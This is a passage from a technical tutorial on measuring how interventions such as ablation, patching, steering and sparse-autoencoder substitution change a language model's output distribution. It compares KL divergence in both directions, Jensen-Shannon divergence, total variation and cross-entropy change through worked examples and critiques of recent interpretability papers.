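About half of the probability moves in both cases, yet the two directions rank the interventions in opposite orders.

Park and colleagues also demonstrate the difference on a language model by seeking a compromise between two prompts, one that favours "Paris" and one that favours "Berlin". Minimising the average reverse KL to the two original distributions suppresses both cities and promotes words that fit both prompts, such as "the" and "called", because reverse KL heavily penalises giving probability to a token that one of the prompts makes unlikely. Minimising the average forward KL gives a plain mixture in which both cities keep some probability, because forward KL penalises leaving out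 a token that one of the prompts makes likely.

Forward KL is the natural default for ablation, patching and SAE substitution, where the question is usually how well the clean prediction is preserved. The choice is less clear for steering. Park and colleagues derive a steering method that reaches a chosen concept strength at the lowest forward KL, because they want to preserve everything else the model would have predicted. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalises reverse KL while searching for steering vectors that increase reward. The text in that work comes from the steered model, so it makes sense to weight each token by how often that model would produce it. Both directions use the same log-probabilities, so reporting both takes little extra computation, and a large gap between them is informative.

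### Why KL stays finite but can be very large

KL(p || q) is infinite if q gives zero probability to a token that has positive probability under p. Softmax rules this out as long as the logits are finite, because an exponential is always positive. But the probability can still be very close to zero. If the clean model gives a token probability 0.9 and the intervention cuts it to 10⁻⁹, that token alone contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 10⁻⁹), or 18.6 nats.

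KL in either direction cannot exceed the largest logit change minus the smallest. In the Rome example, these changes are 1 and −1, so KL could not have been above 2. Entesari and colleagues prove another limit, half the sum of the squared logit changes, which is tighter when the changes are small.

In practice, therefore, an infinite KL usually comes from how it was computed. The researcher may have computed probabilities before taking logarithms, so that a tiny probability was rounded to zero, or may have passed the logits through a sampling filter such as top-k, which keeps the k most likely tokens and sets the probabilities of the rest to zero. KL should be computed from the unfiltered logits. Some code avoids infinities by adding a small constant such as 10⁻¹⁰ to every probability, but this caps each log ratio at about 23 and can hide the cases where the intervention did the most damage.

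### KL as a function of the logit changes

Since an intervention affects the output through the logits, it helps to write KL in terms of them. Let dz_i = z′_i − z_i. Substituting the two log-softmax formulas gives

ln p_i − ln q_i = ln Σ_j exp(z_j + dz_j) − ln Σ_j exp(z_j) − dz_i

The first two terms are the same for every token. Their difference is the logarithm of Σ_j exp(z_j) exp(dz_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k), and since exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k) is p_j, it equals ln Σ_j p_j exp(dz_j). Averaging over p then gives

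KL(p || q) = ln( Σ_i p_i exp(dz_i) ) − Σ_i p_i dz_i

In the Rome example, the first term is −0.411 and the second sum is −0.730, and the difference is again 0.318. Park and colleagues express the same fact geometrically. The function A(z) = ln Σ exp(z_i) is convex and its slope at z is p, so KL is the gap between the value of A after the change and the value on the tangent line at z. A convex function never lies below its tangent line, so KL is never negative. Entesari and colleagues give the reverse version, Σ q_i dz_i − ln Σ p_i exp(dz_i), which is 0.411 in the example.

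For small changes the formula becomes simpler. Write E for the average of dz under p and S for the average of its square. Since exp(dz) ≈ 1 + dz + dz²/2, the sum inside the logarithm is about 1 + E + S/2. Since ln(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2, its logarithm is about E + S/2 − E²/2. Subtracting E leaves

KL(p || q) ≈ ½ (S − E²) = ½ Var_p(dz)

or half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its clean probability. The reverse KL has the same leading term, as Entesari and colleagues show, so for small interventions the direction hardly matters.

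Under this approximation, adding the same amount to every logit gives a KL of zero because the changes have no variance, which is correct because such a shift doesn't affect the softmax output. Doubling a small logit change roughly quadruples KL. A KL of 0.02 means that the logit changes had a standard deviation of about 0.2 among the tokens that had high probability under the clean model, since ½ × 0.2² = 0.02.

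The approximation is inaccurate when the logit changes are large. In the Rome example, half the variance is 0.213, a third below the exact value of 0.318. With logit changes a tenth as big, the two values are 0.0021 and 0.0022. The approximation can be too high or too low, so it is not a bound. A wide gap between forward and reverse KL is a sign that the changes are too large for the approximation to work.

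Entesari and colleagues add their steering vectors just before the unembedding matrix, so the logit changes are that matrix times the vector. An intervention at an earlier layer requires carrying the same variance back through the later layers, which the Fisher matrix does.

### The same push counts for less when the model is confident

If an intervention adds 1 to the logit of one token and leaves the others alone, the log-sum formula reduces to KL = ln(1 − p + p·e) − p, where p is that token's clean probability and e is 2.718:

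| Clean probability of the token | Forward KL |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00072 |
| 0.1 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.120 |
| 0.9 | 0.035 |
| 0.99 | 0.0037 |
| 0.999 | 0.00037 |

The same push gives a KL divergence more than 300 times larger at a probability of 0.5 than at 0.999. The variance formula accounts for this, because half the variance here is ½ p(1 − p), which is close to zero when one outcome is nearly certain.

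For a confident prediction, KL stays low until the token's lead is almost gone. A token with probability 0.999 leads all other tokens combined by 6.9 logits. Lowering its logit by 1 gives a KL of 0.0007. If its logit has already been lowered by 5.9, lowering it by 1 more reduces its probability to about 0.5 and adds 0.38 to the KL. A component can therefore look irrelevant by KL even if removing it halves the token's lead. Two such components can each look irrelevant when removed separately, even if removing both would change the answer.

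*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) raises a closely related objection to probabilities and log-probabilities. It points out that moving a token from 99% to 99.9999% requires its logit to rise by 9.22, yet changes its log-probability by only 0.01 nats. Forward KL is somewhat more sensitive, at 0.082 nats, because the remaining tokens lose nearly all of their probability. Reverse KL is 0.010 nats. Both are low for a logit change of that size, which, as the paper stresses, also implies a large change in the activations.

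"Forbidden Facts" uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and proves that adding c to a token's logit changes its log-odds by exactly c, however confident the model was. In its experiments, Llama-2-7b-chat was asked to complete a fact without saying a forbidden word. When the forbidden word was irrelevant, the model named California as the state of the Golden Gate Bridge with probability 0.963. When the prompt also described the assistant as being "from California", the probability fell to 0.177, because components that suppress forbidden words now acted on the answer. Patching the strongest of these components from the first prompt raised the probability to 0.373.

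That patch raised the log-odds by 1.02. Grouping all other tokens together gives a lower bound of 0.092 on its forward KL. If a component raised the log-odds by the same amount in the first prompt, where the probability was 0.963, the same calculation would give 0.014. Ranking components by KL would therefore make the second effect look about a seventh as large as the first, even though both change the log-odds equally.

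KL gives the better ranking if a researcher wants to know whether users would notice the intervention, because it stays low when the model gives nearly the same answers. Log-odds or a logit difference is safer for finding which components produce a prediction, but the researcher must decide in advance which answer to follow. In either case, a KL averaged over prompts on which the model is nearly certain is a poor guide to the KL on prompts where it is less certain, unless the paper also reports the clean model's entropy or top probability.

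### Tokens the clean model considered unlikely

Because forward KL weights each token by p, changes among unlikely tokens barely affect it. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the other probabilities fall to compensate, forward KL is only 0.001 and reverse KL is 0.006. By contrast, the squared difference in log-probability for that one token is 47.7.

Researchers who evaluate SAEs disagree about whether forward KL should give so little weight to tokens the model considers unlikely. Some argue that a faithful reconstruction should preserve the whole output distribution, and that any measure covering less will miss errors. Others think much of the distribution may be noise. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each one some probability, and an SAE that fails to reproduce the difference between one in a million and two in a million may not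 have missed anything a person would want explained. On this view, forward KL is a reasonable compromise because it covers every token to which the model gave substantial probability and mostly disregards the rest.

The compromise seems right for SAEs, where the aim is to account for what the model does. It is harder to defend for an intervention that might introduce new behavior. If the model produces millions of answers, one in a thousand is a high rate for a token that begins a harmful answer, but the forward KL of 0.001 would be too small to reveal the problem. A researcher with a particular rare token in mind should report its log-probability in both runs.

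### KL and the change in cross-entropy loss

Many papers report the change in cross-entropy loss, or ΔCE, beside KL or in place of it. Cross-entropy loss is the surprise of the token that actually comes next in the text, so if that token is y,

ΔCE = ln p_y − ln q_y

KL averages this same log ratio over the clean model's predictions, while ΔCE takes it for the one token in the text. Researchers then average ΔCE over many positions.

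ΔCE and forward KL can differ greatly at a single position. Suppose the clean model assigns probability 0.4 to the correct token, 0.599 to a second token and 0.001 to a third, and an intervention swaps the last two probabilities, so the model now favors a different wrong token. ΔCE is zero because the correct token still has probability 0.4, but forward KL is 3.82 nats.

KL does not measure whether a change is good or bad. If there are only two possible answers, an intervention that raises the probability of the correct one from 0.2 to 0.8 has a forward KL of 0.83, and so does one that lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2. ΔCE is −1.39 in the first case and +1.39 in the second. People often call KL the "damage" done by an intervention, which assumes that the clean model was right.

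Let r_i be the frequency with which token i really follows in contexts like this one. The expected change in loss is Σ r_i (ln p_i − ln q_i), which equals the forward KL if the clean model's probabilities are perfectly accurate, so that r equals p. In that case, any intervention that changed the probabilities would raise the average loss by the KL. If an intervention lowers the average loss instead, the clean probabilities were wrong in some systematic way and the intervention happened to correct part of the error.

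Some SAE papers report the share of the loss recovered, 1 − ΔCE / (loss after zero ablation − clean loss). Zero-ablating a whole layer's residual stream raises the loss so much that this share is nearly always close to 1, which makes the unscaled ΔCE more informative. In *ScopeSAE*, for example, an SAE that raises the loss by 0.11 still has a share of 0.98.

### A higher KL with a lower loss

*ScopeSAE* also contains an unusual case in which the two measures point in opposite directions. Most SAEs reconstruct activations from one fixed layer. This one chooses, for each token, the layer whose activation most affects the prediction according to the gradient, and writes the reconstruction back there. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct this lowered the loss by 0.20, so that the model predicted text better with the reconstructions than with its own activations. Yet the KL was far higher than for two standard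 alternatives, TopK and RouteSAE:

| SAE | ΔCE | KL as reported | KL divided by 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 495 | 0.97 |
| ScopeSAE, fine-tuned to reduce KL | +0.07 | 98 | 0.19 |
| TopK | +0.10 | 109 | 0.21 |
| RouteSAE | +0.11 | 83 | 0.16 |

The reported values cannot be averages per token, because a KL of 495 would require logits to shift by at least 495. The paper computes KL for its fine-tuning with "batchmean" on texts of 512 tokens, so the figures are most likely sums over a text. The last column assumes this, but the paper does not confirm it.

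The paper interprets the high KL as sharper prediction. On this interpretation, the SAE discards parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction, which moves probability towards the correct token and therefore away from the clean distribution. Some evidence supports this. The loss fell by 0.438 where the clean model's top guess was correct and rose by 0.144 where it was wrong, as would happen if the model became more confident in that guess. Selecting the layer using the correct next token might have leaked the answer, but selecting it using the model's own top guess lowered the loss just as much (−0.206).

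The fine-tuning experiment supports the paper's account less than the paper suggests. Training the SAE's decoder to reduce KL removed the improvement in loss. But reducing KL pulls the output towards the clean model's, so the loss would approach the clean model's whether the original KL of 495 came from sharpening or from something else.

There is also reason to doubt that sharpening explains most of the KL. In its simplest form, sharpening raises the probability of the top guess and scales all other tokens down by the same factor. If it lowers their log-probabilities by h, forward KL at that position is at most (1 − p)h, where p is the clean probability of the top guess. Where the top guess is wrong, the loss also rises by h, and that rise averaged only 0.144. It is hard for such sharpening to produce an average KL of 0.97 unless it was strong mainly at positions where the model was unsure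 but its top guess was right. If the conversion to tokens is correct, much of the KL probably comes from probability moving among the other tokens, which the loss mostly doesn't measure.

A direct test would be to sharpen the clean model without an SAE. Multiplying all of its logits by one constant, chosen to minimise the loss on separate text, makes every prediction more or less confident without changing the order of the tokens. If this lowers the loss by about 0.20, the clean model was underconfident on this text, and sharpening could account for the improvement. The researcher would then compute KL from the sharpened distribution to the ScopeSAE run. A value far below 0.97 would support the paper's interpretation, while a value near 0.97 would show that the SAE had changed the predictions in some other way.

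The paper's own intervention could provide a second test. It splits the SAE's reconstruction error into a part along the prediction gradient and a part perpendicular to it, and adding the perpendicular part back raised the loss by 0.33. Measuring KL in the same experiment would show whether the output distribution moves away from the clean one because that part is discarded. If so, restoring it should lower KL towards the values for TopK and RouteSAE.

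## Jensen-Shannon divergence, and how each measure responds to the shape of the change

KL divergence gives two values for one intervention, and neither has an upper limit. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) gives a single value between 0 and 0.693 because it compares both the clean output distribution p and the intervened distribution q with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2. Comparing with the midpoint also affects which interventions look large.

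### What the midpoint does

Swapping p and q doesn't change JSD, because m stays the same and the two terms that JSD averages, KL(p || m) and KL(q || m), only switch places.

The midpoint m also keeps JSD finite. Since m is the average of p and q, m_i is at least half of p_i for every token. The ratio p_i/m_i is then at most 2 and its logarithm at most ln 2, so KL(p || m), the weighted average of these logarithms, cannot exceed ln 2. The same bound holds for KL(q || m), and so for JSD, which is their average. JSD reaches ln 2 only if no token has positive probability under both p and q. Softmax gives every token some probability, so a real model can approach this limit but not reach it.

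The limit is ln 2 because JSD measures information about a fair coin flip. Suppose someone flips a coin, samples a token from the clean run if it lands heads and from the intervened run if it lands tails, and shows an observer only the token. JSD is the average information the token gives about the flip, which can't exceed one bit, or ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. Forward KL is the average strength of the evidence for the clean run when the token came from it, which has no upper limit. If an observer is already 99.99% sure which run the token came from, the evidence could still be much stronger, but it would add almost no information about the flip.

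Each token contributes

½ [ p_i ln(p_i/m_i) + q_i ln(q_i/m_i) ]

to JSD. Unlike the terms of KL, this is never negative. If a token has probability a in one run and practically none in the other, it contributes ½ a ln 2, or 0.347a. If its two probabilities are close, it contributes about (p_i − q_i)²/(8m_i), which is far less per unit of probability moved.

*ELKI* (2019), the documentation of an open-source data analysis library, describes triangular discrimination, Σ (p_i − q_i)²/(p_i + q_i), which is related to JSD but takes less computation. JSD in nats always lies between 0.25 and 0.347 times this sum, so the sum can be used to quickly check a JSD implementation.

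With the log-probabilities from the KL code, JSD takes two more lines:

```
log_m = torch.logaddexp(log_p, log_q) - math.log(2)
jsd = 0.5 * (log_p.exp() * (log_p - log_m) + log_q.exp() * (log_q - log_m)).sum(dim=-1)
```

### A quarter of KL for small changes, a ceiling for large ones

For small changes, KL is half the variance of the logit changes, so it grows with the square of the change. The midpoint is half as far from p as q is, which makes KL(p || m) about a quarter of KL(p || q). KL(q || m) is about a quarter as well, and so is their average, JSD. The rule becomes less accurate as the change grows, as the following values for a clean distribution of (0.5, 0.5) show:

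| Intervened distribution | Forward KL | JSD | JSD / KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.0204 | 0.0051 | 0.248 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.144 | 0.034 | 0.235 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 1.61 | 0.193 | 0.120 |
| (0.999999, 0.000001) | 6.21 | 0.216 | 0.035 |

A paper that reports a JSD of 0.01 and one that reports a KL of 0.04 may therefore have measured changes of the same size.

The last row is also close to the largest JSD that can result from making this model more certain. Even if the intervened model were completely certain of one token, JSD would be 0.216, because the two distributions would still share half of the clean probability. Dividing this by ln 2 and calling it a percentage of the maximum change would give 31%, even though the intervention would have removed all of the model's uncertainty.

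JSD approaches ln 2 when the intervention replaces the clean prediction. Suppose the clean model is certain of one token, P = (1, 0), and the intervention leaves that token a probability of only e, so that Q = (e, 1 − e):

| e | Forward KL | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.665 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.6926 |
| 0.00000001 | 18.4 | 0.6931 |

Between the last two rows, forward KL doubles while JSD rises by only 0.0005. Someone reading a single answer would hardly notice a difference between any of the three rows, because the model nearly always produces the other token. Over many samples the difference would show, since the original token would appear once in a hundred samples in the first row and only once in a hundred million in the last. The difference also matters to a researcher who wants to know how much another component would have to add to the original token's logit to make that token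 likely again.

### Divergence or distance?

JSD is not a distance in the mathematical sense because it can violate the triangle inequality, which requires that going through an intermediate point never make the total smaller. The JSD between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0.693, but the JSD between each of them and (0.5, 0.5) is 0.216, so the two steps through that point add up to only 0.432. If we take the square root of each JSD, the two steps are 0.465 each and add up to 0.929, which is more than the direct 0.833, as the inequality requires.

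*Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) proves that every probability distribution can be represented as a point in a Hilbert space, a generalisation of ordinary space to possibly infinitely many dimensions, so that the straight-line distance between any two points is the square root of the JSD between their distributions. Straight-line distances obey the triangle inequality, so the square root of JSD always does too.

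The two quantities have nearly the same name, and authors also use different logarithm bases. *Hilbert Exclusion* (2016), a paper on searching large collections by distance, notes that authors use the term "Jensen-Shannon divergence" with slightly different meanings, and defines its own version with base-2 logarithms and a range from 0 to 1. In *ELKI*, the function that returns the square root has "Sqrt" in its name, but SciPy, a widely used Python library, calls its equivalent function *jensenshannon*.

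The difference can be large enough to change how a reader interprets a result. Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*, report a Jensen-Shannon distance of about 0.67 for the association between buggy or fixed code and a code model's loss, and elsewhere call the measure simply "Jensen Shannon". Someone who met the number without its formula could convert it to JSD in nats in four ways:

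| If 0.67 is | JSD in nats |
|---|---|
| a divergence with natural logarithms | 0.67 |
| a divergence with base-2 logarithms | 0.46 |
| a distance with natural logarithms | 0.45 |
| a distance with base-2 logarithms | 0.31 |

The highest of these values would mean that the two distributions hardly overlap, and the lowest that they overlap considerably.

A researcher can run a Jensen-Shannon function on (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25) to find out whether it returns the divergence or the distance, and in which unit. The divergence is 0.034 in nats and 0.049 in bits, and the corresponding distances are 0.184 and 0.221. Two distributions with no token in common are a worse test, because the divergence and the distance are both 1 in base 2.

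### One clean distribution, three changes

Suppose the clean model continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" at probability 0.90, "Italy" at 0.08, "the" at 0.019999 and "Paris" at 0.000001. Three interventions change this distribution in different ways:

- **Head shift:** "Rome" falls to 0.70 and "Italy" rises to 0.28.
- **Tail deletion:** "the" falls to 0.000001 and "Rome" gains what it loses.
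- **New token:** "Paris" rises to 0.10 and the others shrink in proportion, to about 0.81, 0.072 and 0.018.

| Change | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JSD | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head shift | 0.126 | 0.175 | 0.0357 | 0.20 |
| Tail deletion | **0.178** | 0.020 | 0.0070 | 0.02 |
| New token | 0.105 | **1.056** | **0.0360** | 0.10 |

The largest change is the tail deletion by forward KL, the new token by reverse KL and the head shift by total variation. JSD puts the new token and the head shift practically level. Breaking each total down by token explains why:

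| Change | Token | Clean → intervened | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head shift | Rome | 0.90 → 0.70 | 0.226 | −0.176 | 0.006 |
| Head shift | Italy | 0.08 → 0.28 | −0.100 | 0.351 | 0.029 |
| Tail deletion | Rome | 0.90 → 0.92 | −0.020 | 0.020 | 0.0001 |
| Tail deletion | the | 0.02 → 0.000001 | 0.198 | −0.00001 | 0.007 |
| New token | the other three | 1.00 → 0.90 | 0.105 | −0.095 | 0.001 |
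| New token | Paris | 0.000001 → 0.10 | −0.00001 | 1.151 | 0.035 |

In the tail deletion, "the" loses only 0.02 of probability, but it becomes 20,000 times less likely. The logarithm of that ratio is 9.9, and forward KL multiplies it by the clean probability, 0.02, to give 0.198. The head shift moves ten times as much probability, but the logarithm of the ratio for "Rome" is only 0.25, and the gain of "Italy" offsets nearly half of the contribution from "Rome". In the deletion, each further tenfold reduction in the probability of "the" would add 0.046 to forward KL, even though the model already almost never produces the token.

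Reverse KL weights tokens by their intervened probability, so the deleted token hardly counts. "Paris" becomes 100,000 times more likely, and its weight of 0.10 times the logarithm of that ratio, 11.5, gives 1.151. The result therefore depends on the clean probability of "Paris". If that had been one in a billion instead of one in a million, reverse KL would have been 1.75, while the other three measures would have stayed practically the same.

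JSD limits this effect because no probability can exceed twice the midpoint. "Paris" contributes 0.035 whether its clean probability was one in a million or one in a billion. JSD still depends on the kind of change. JSD divided by total variation is 0.36 for the new token and 0.35 for the tail deletion, but only 0.18 for the head shift, where probability moves between tokens that are plausible in both runs. The new token therefore produces about the same JSD as a head shift that moves twice as much probability.

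Total variation depends only on how much probability moves, so it is the only one of the four measures that ranks the changes by how often the model's next word would differ. None of the four reflects the fact that "Italy" is also a correct continuation and "Paris" is not.

### Peaked and flat clean distributions

The clean distribution affects every one of these measures, as a model with two possible tokens shows. If an intervention lowers the logit of the first token by 3, the results depend on how confident the clean model was in it:

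| Probability, clean → intervened | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JSD | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.047 | 0.855 | 0.502 | 0.145 | 0.453 |
| 0.9 → 0.309 | 0.768 | 1.004 | 0.199 | 0.591 |
| 0.999 → 0.980 | 0.016 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.019 |

All four measures are far smaller in the last row, so JSD, like KL, can be small despite a large change in the logits when the original prediction is confident. JSD and total variation are largest in the middle row, where the intervention is just strong enough to overturn a fairly confident prediction. Which KL direction is larger also changes between the rows, because at 0.5 the intervention mainly removes a likely token, while at 0.9 and 0.999 it promotes an unlikely one.

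A flat distribution has the opposite problem, because small disturbances count almost in full. Suppose an intervention adds independent random noise to every logit, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The average squared logit change is σ², and the square of the weighted average change has an expected value of σ² Σ p_i². The expected variance of the logit changes is therefore

σ² (1 − Σ p_i²)

The sum Σ p_i² is nearly 0 if the probability is spread over many tokens and nearly 1 if one token has almost all of it. Noise with σ = 0.2 gives a KL of about 0.02 in either direction, a JSD of 0.005 and a total variation of 0.08 when the distribution is spread over thousands of tokens. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and many others share the rest, the same noise gives a KL of about 0.0004, a JSD of 0.0001 and a total variation of 0.002. An SAE that adds a little noise everywhere will therefore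 appear to do most of its damage at positions where the text could continue in many ways.

The measures also don't depend on how many tokens share a change. If a clean model gives 1,000 tokens equal probability, and an intervention multiplies the probability of half of them by 1.5 and of the other half by 0.5, no token's probability changes by more than 0.0005. Yet forward KL is 0.144, JSD is 0.034 and total variation is 0.25, the same values as when a model with two tokens goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.25). The measures therefore give the same values to a trivial change among 1,000 interchangeable first names and a nontrivial change between "yes" and "no".

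Reverse KL has an upper limit when the clean distribution is flat. If the clean model gives each of k tokens probability 1/k, reverse KL is ln k minus the entropy of the intervened distribution, so it cannot exceed ln k, which is 10.8 for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Forward KL has no such limit, because the intervention can make any of those tokens arbitrarily unlikely.

### Why recent studies chose JSD

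Several 2026 studies give reasons for using JSD, some of which apply equally well to KL. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, studied what happens inside the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B when a chain-of-thought prompt makes it reason step by step. They ran 32 simple mathematical word problems with such a prompt and with one that asks for the answer directly. They then patched attention-head outputs from the reasoning run, one reasoning token at a time, into the direct run just after the words "The answer is". They used JSD between the patched run and the reasoning run to measure how close the patch had brought the model to its reasoning behaviour, so a low value means that the patch succeeded rather than that it had no effect.

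They chose JSD because they expected reasoning to reshape the whole output distribution, not just the top prediction. That is a good reason to use a divergence instead of a score for one answer, but it doesn't favor JSD over KL, which also covers the whole vocabulary. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), another patching study, used KL for much the same reason. Its model ranked the correct answer near the top so rarely that only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed a knowledge check, which made accuracy too unstable to use.

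Dura and colleagues also tested how much using JSD instead of a logit margin affected which heads they selected. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the other tokens. For each question, they selected one set of heads by JSD and another by how much of the margin the patch recovered. On average, the two sets shared 78.7% of the heads in the smaller set, compared with only 15.3% when the researchers patched in random activations instead.

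A similar distinction applies when researchers train an intervention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses methods that learn which part of an activation to patch from a source prompt. One method, DAS, trains with cross-entropy on the source prompt's answer, which reaches zero only when the patched model is certain of that answer. The loss can therefore keep falling after the effect exceeds that of patching the entire activation. A later variant, CDAS, instead minimises JSD to the source run's distribution, so exceeding the source run's confidence doesn't lower the loss. This advantage comes from the choice of target, since KL to the same distribution is also zero only when the two distributions match. JSD has a disadvantage for training because it is nearly flat when the distributions are far apart. In the earlier example with e = 0.0001, slightly raising the first token's logit lowers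 forward KL at a rate of about 1 nat per logit, but JSD at only 0.0005.

#### Symmetry

Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *IHDec*, measured how strongly the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies influence its answer. They deleted one of these from the input, rather than changing an activation, and computed JSD between the distributions for the answer's first token with and without it. They argue that ablation has no direction, since the aim is to measure how far apart two distributions are "without designating either as the reference", and that KL would impose an arbitrary order on them.

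But an intervention usually has a natural reference: the clean run, which shows what the model would have done without the intervention. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the reference is the full prompt, because the model actually receives it, while the shortened prompt exists only for the measurement. Having a natural reference gives a reason to choose forward KL.

Because JSD is symmetric, it also discards the direction of a change. JSD is 0.036 whether an intervention introduces "Paris" at a probability of 0.10 or an ablation removes it from that probability, while forward KL is 0.105 for the introduction and 1.056 for the removal. A symmetric measure makes more sense when neither run is the default, as when a researcher compares two steering vectors or two prompts that differ only in a name.

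The size of a change also does not show which instruction the model followed. Liu and colleagues say the intended hierarchy is violated when a lower-priority role has more influence than a higher-priority one. But in longer conversations, the system prompt no longer had more influence than the user's messages on average, even where the model followed the hierarchy correctly. One likely explanation is that the user's messages contain the request itself, so deleting them changes the answer whether or not they conflict with the system prompt. KL would have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that JSD is a proxy for influence and that a large value does not prove a direct causal effect.

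#### The link to classification error

Liu and colleagues also argue that JSD is a lower bound on the Bayes error, which is wrong if taken literally. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible guess about which of the two distributions a token came from. If the distributions have no token in common, that guess is always right, so the error is 0, but JSD is 0.693.

The conclusion they draw, that a small JSD guarantees a small change, is nevertheless correct. With both runs equally likely, the best guess is always the run that gives the token the higher probability, and its error rate is (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation in terms of KL, states that TV is at most √(KL/2). Applying it to the distances from p and q to the midpoint gives

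TV ≤ √(2 JSD)

The tail deletion has a JSD of 0.0070, so total variation is at most 0.118 and the error is at least 0.44, close to the 0.5 of a blind guess. The actual total variation is 0.02 and the actual error is 0.49. However, Pinsker's inequality applied directly to forward or reverse KL gives the same kind of guarantee, so the argument does not favour JSD. The guarantee also applies only to a single sampled token, so it does not rule out rare harmful answers.

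#### Boundedness

The strongest reason for choosing JSD is its upper limit, although Liu and colleagues overstate the benefit. They write that KL often becomes infinite because removing a role leaves zero probability on tokens that the full prompt supports. With softmax outputs, this happens only if the code rounds or filters a probability to zero. They also expect the limit to make scores comparable across roles, turns and models. A shared scale from 0 to 0.693 does not make scores comparable on its own, since the same push of 3 logits gave a JSD of 0.199 at one level of confidence and 0.005 at another.

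Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, make a more careful case. They gave five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters pairs of conversations that ended in a request for film recommendations. One conversation in each pair contained hints about the user's race, gender or age, and the other was neutral. To find the layers that carry this information, they patched the last token's activation from the hinted conversation into the neutral one, layer by layer, and calculated

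score = 1 − JSD(patched, hinted) / (JSD(neutral, hinted) + 0.005)

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. They chose JSD because the first part of a film title may have substantial probability in one conversation and almost none in the other, and KL can then become arbitrarily large. (On the high-divergence samples they inspected, 20 tokens made up over 90% of JSD.)

The division and the cut-off would also keep a score based on KL between 0 and 1, so the upper limit of JSD is not what makes their scores manageable. The important difference is how each measure would score a partial recovery. Suppose a title has a probability of nearly 1 in the hinted conversation and 10⁻⁸ in the neutral one, and patching a layer raises it to 10⁻⁴. KL from the hinted to the patched distribution falls from 18.4 to 9.2, so a KL-based score would be 0.5. JSD falls only from 0.6931 to 0.6926, which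 gives a score of about 0.008. (A layer with no effect at all would score 0.007, because of the constant in the denominator.)

Both scores are defensible. The model would still almost never recommend the film, so the layer has little effect on behaviour by itself. But it supplies half of the change in log-probability, so researchers looking for every component that contributes to a prediction could miss important ones if they rank layers by JSD.

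The score can also overstate partial recovery when the distributions are closer together. If the patched distribution is an even mixture of the neutral and hinted ones, the patch has moved half the probability needed for full recovery. By the quarter rule, the remaining JSD is about a quarter of the original, so the score is about 0.75 (ignoring the small constant in the denominator). Using the square root of JSD would give about 0.5.

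Yan and colleagues repeated their ranking of layers with total variation and with a symmetric version of KL to check how much the choice of divergence affected their results. Between 7 and 9 of the top 10 layers stayed the same, whereas two random selections of 10 layers from a model with 32 would share about 3. The choice therefore makes little difference to their main correlation analysis, which averages over the top 10 layers. It could matter more for their attempt to remove the effect of the hints, which uses only the top two layers for each attribute, because the overlap in the top 10 does not show whether those two stayed the same.

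## Why activation measures and output measures can disagree

A model small enough to check by hand can produce both kinds of disagreement. Its activation has four coordinates, and it chooses between three tokens. The first token's logit is the second coordinate, the second token's logit is the third coordinate, and the third token's logit is always 0. The model has no normalisation. In the clean run the activation is (50, 2, 0, 0), so the logits are (2, 0, 0) and the probabilities are 0.787, 0.1065 and 0.1065. Two interventions have very different effects:

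| Intervened activation | Cosine | Relative L2 | Forward KL | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 2, 0, 50) | 0.707 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| (50, 0, 2, 0) | 0.998 | 0.06 | 1.36 | 0.293 |

The first intervention turns the activation by 45 degrees without changing any probability, while the second turns it by about 3 degrees and makes the second token as likely as the first token was before. Relative L2 distance also ranks the first intervention's change as larger, so reporting it alongside cosine similarity does not resolve the disagreement with the output measures.

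Both activation measures treat the four coordinates alike, while the output depends only on the second and third. The first coordinate is a dominant dimension, so it also keeps the cosine of the second intervention near 1. Adding a final RMSNorm would change little. If its scale left the clean logits at (2, 0, 0), the first intervention would lengthen the vector, and the normalization would then shrink the first logit to 1.41, giving a KL of 0.03 instead of 0.

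### From the change vector to KL

For small changes we can calculate how much KL a change vector will cause. Let v be the change vector, and let J be the Jacobian from the activation to the logits. J is a table of slopes with one row per vocabulary token and one column per dimension of the activation, and each entry gives the rate at which that token's logit rises as that dimension rises. For a small v, the logit changes are

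dz ≈ Jv

KL is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its clean probability. That variance is

Σ p_i dz_i² − (Σ p_i dz_i)² = dzᵀ F dz, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where diag(p) has the clean probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. F is the softmax Fisher matrix. Substituting Jv for dz gives

KL ≈ ½ vᵀJᵀFJv

The matrix in the middle, G = JᵀFJ, is the Fisher matrix pulled back to the activations. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same matrix with the covariance of the unembedding vectors in place of F and a Jacobian that stops at the final-layer vector.

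In the four-coordinate model, J picks out only the second and third coordinates, so G has zeros everywhere else. For the change (0, −0.2, 0.2, 0), the formula gives 0.0086 and the exact KL is 0.0093. For the second intervention in the table, which is ten times as large, the formula gives 0.86 and the exact KL is 1.36.
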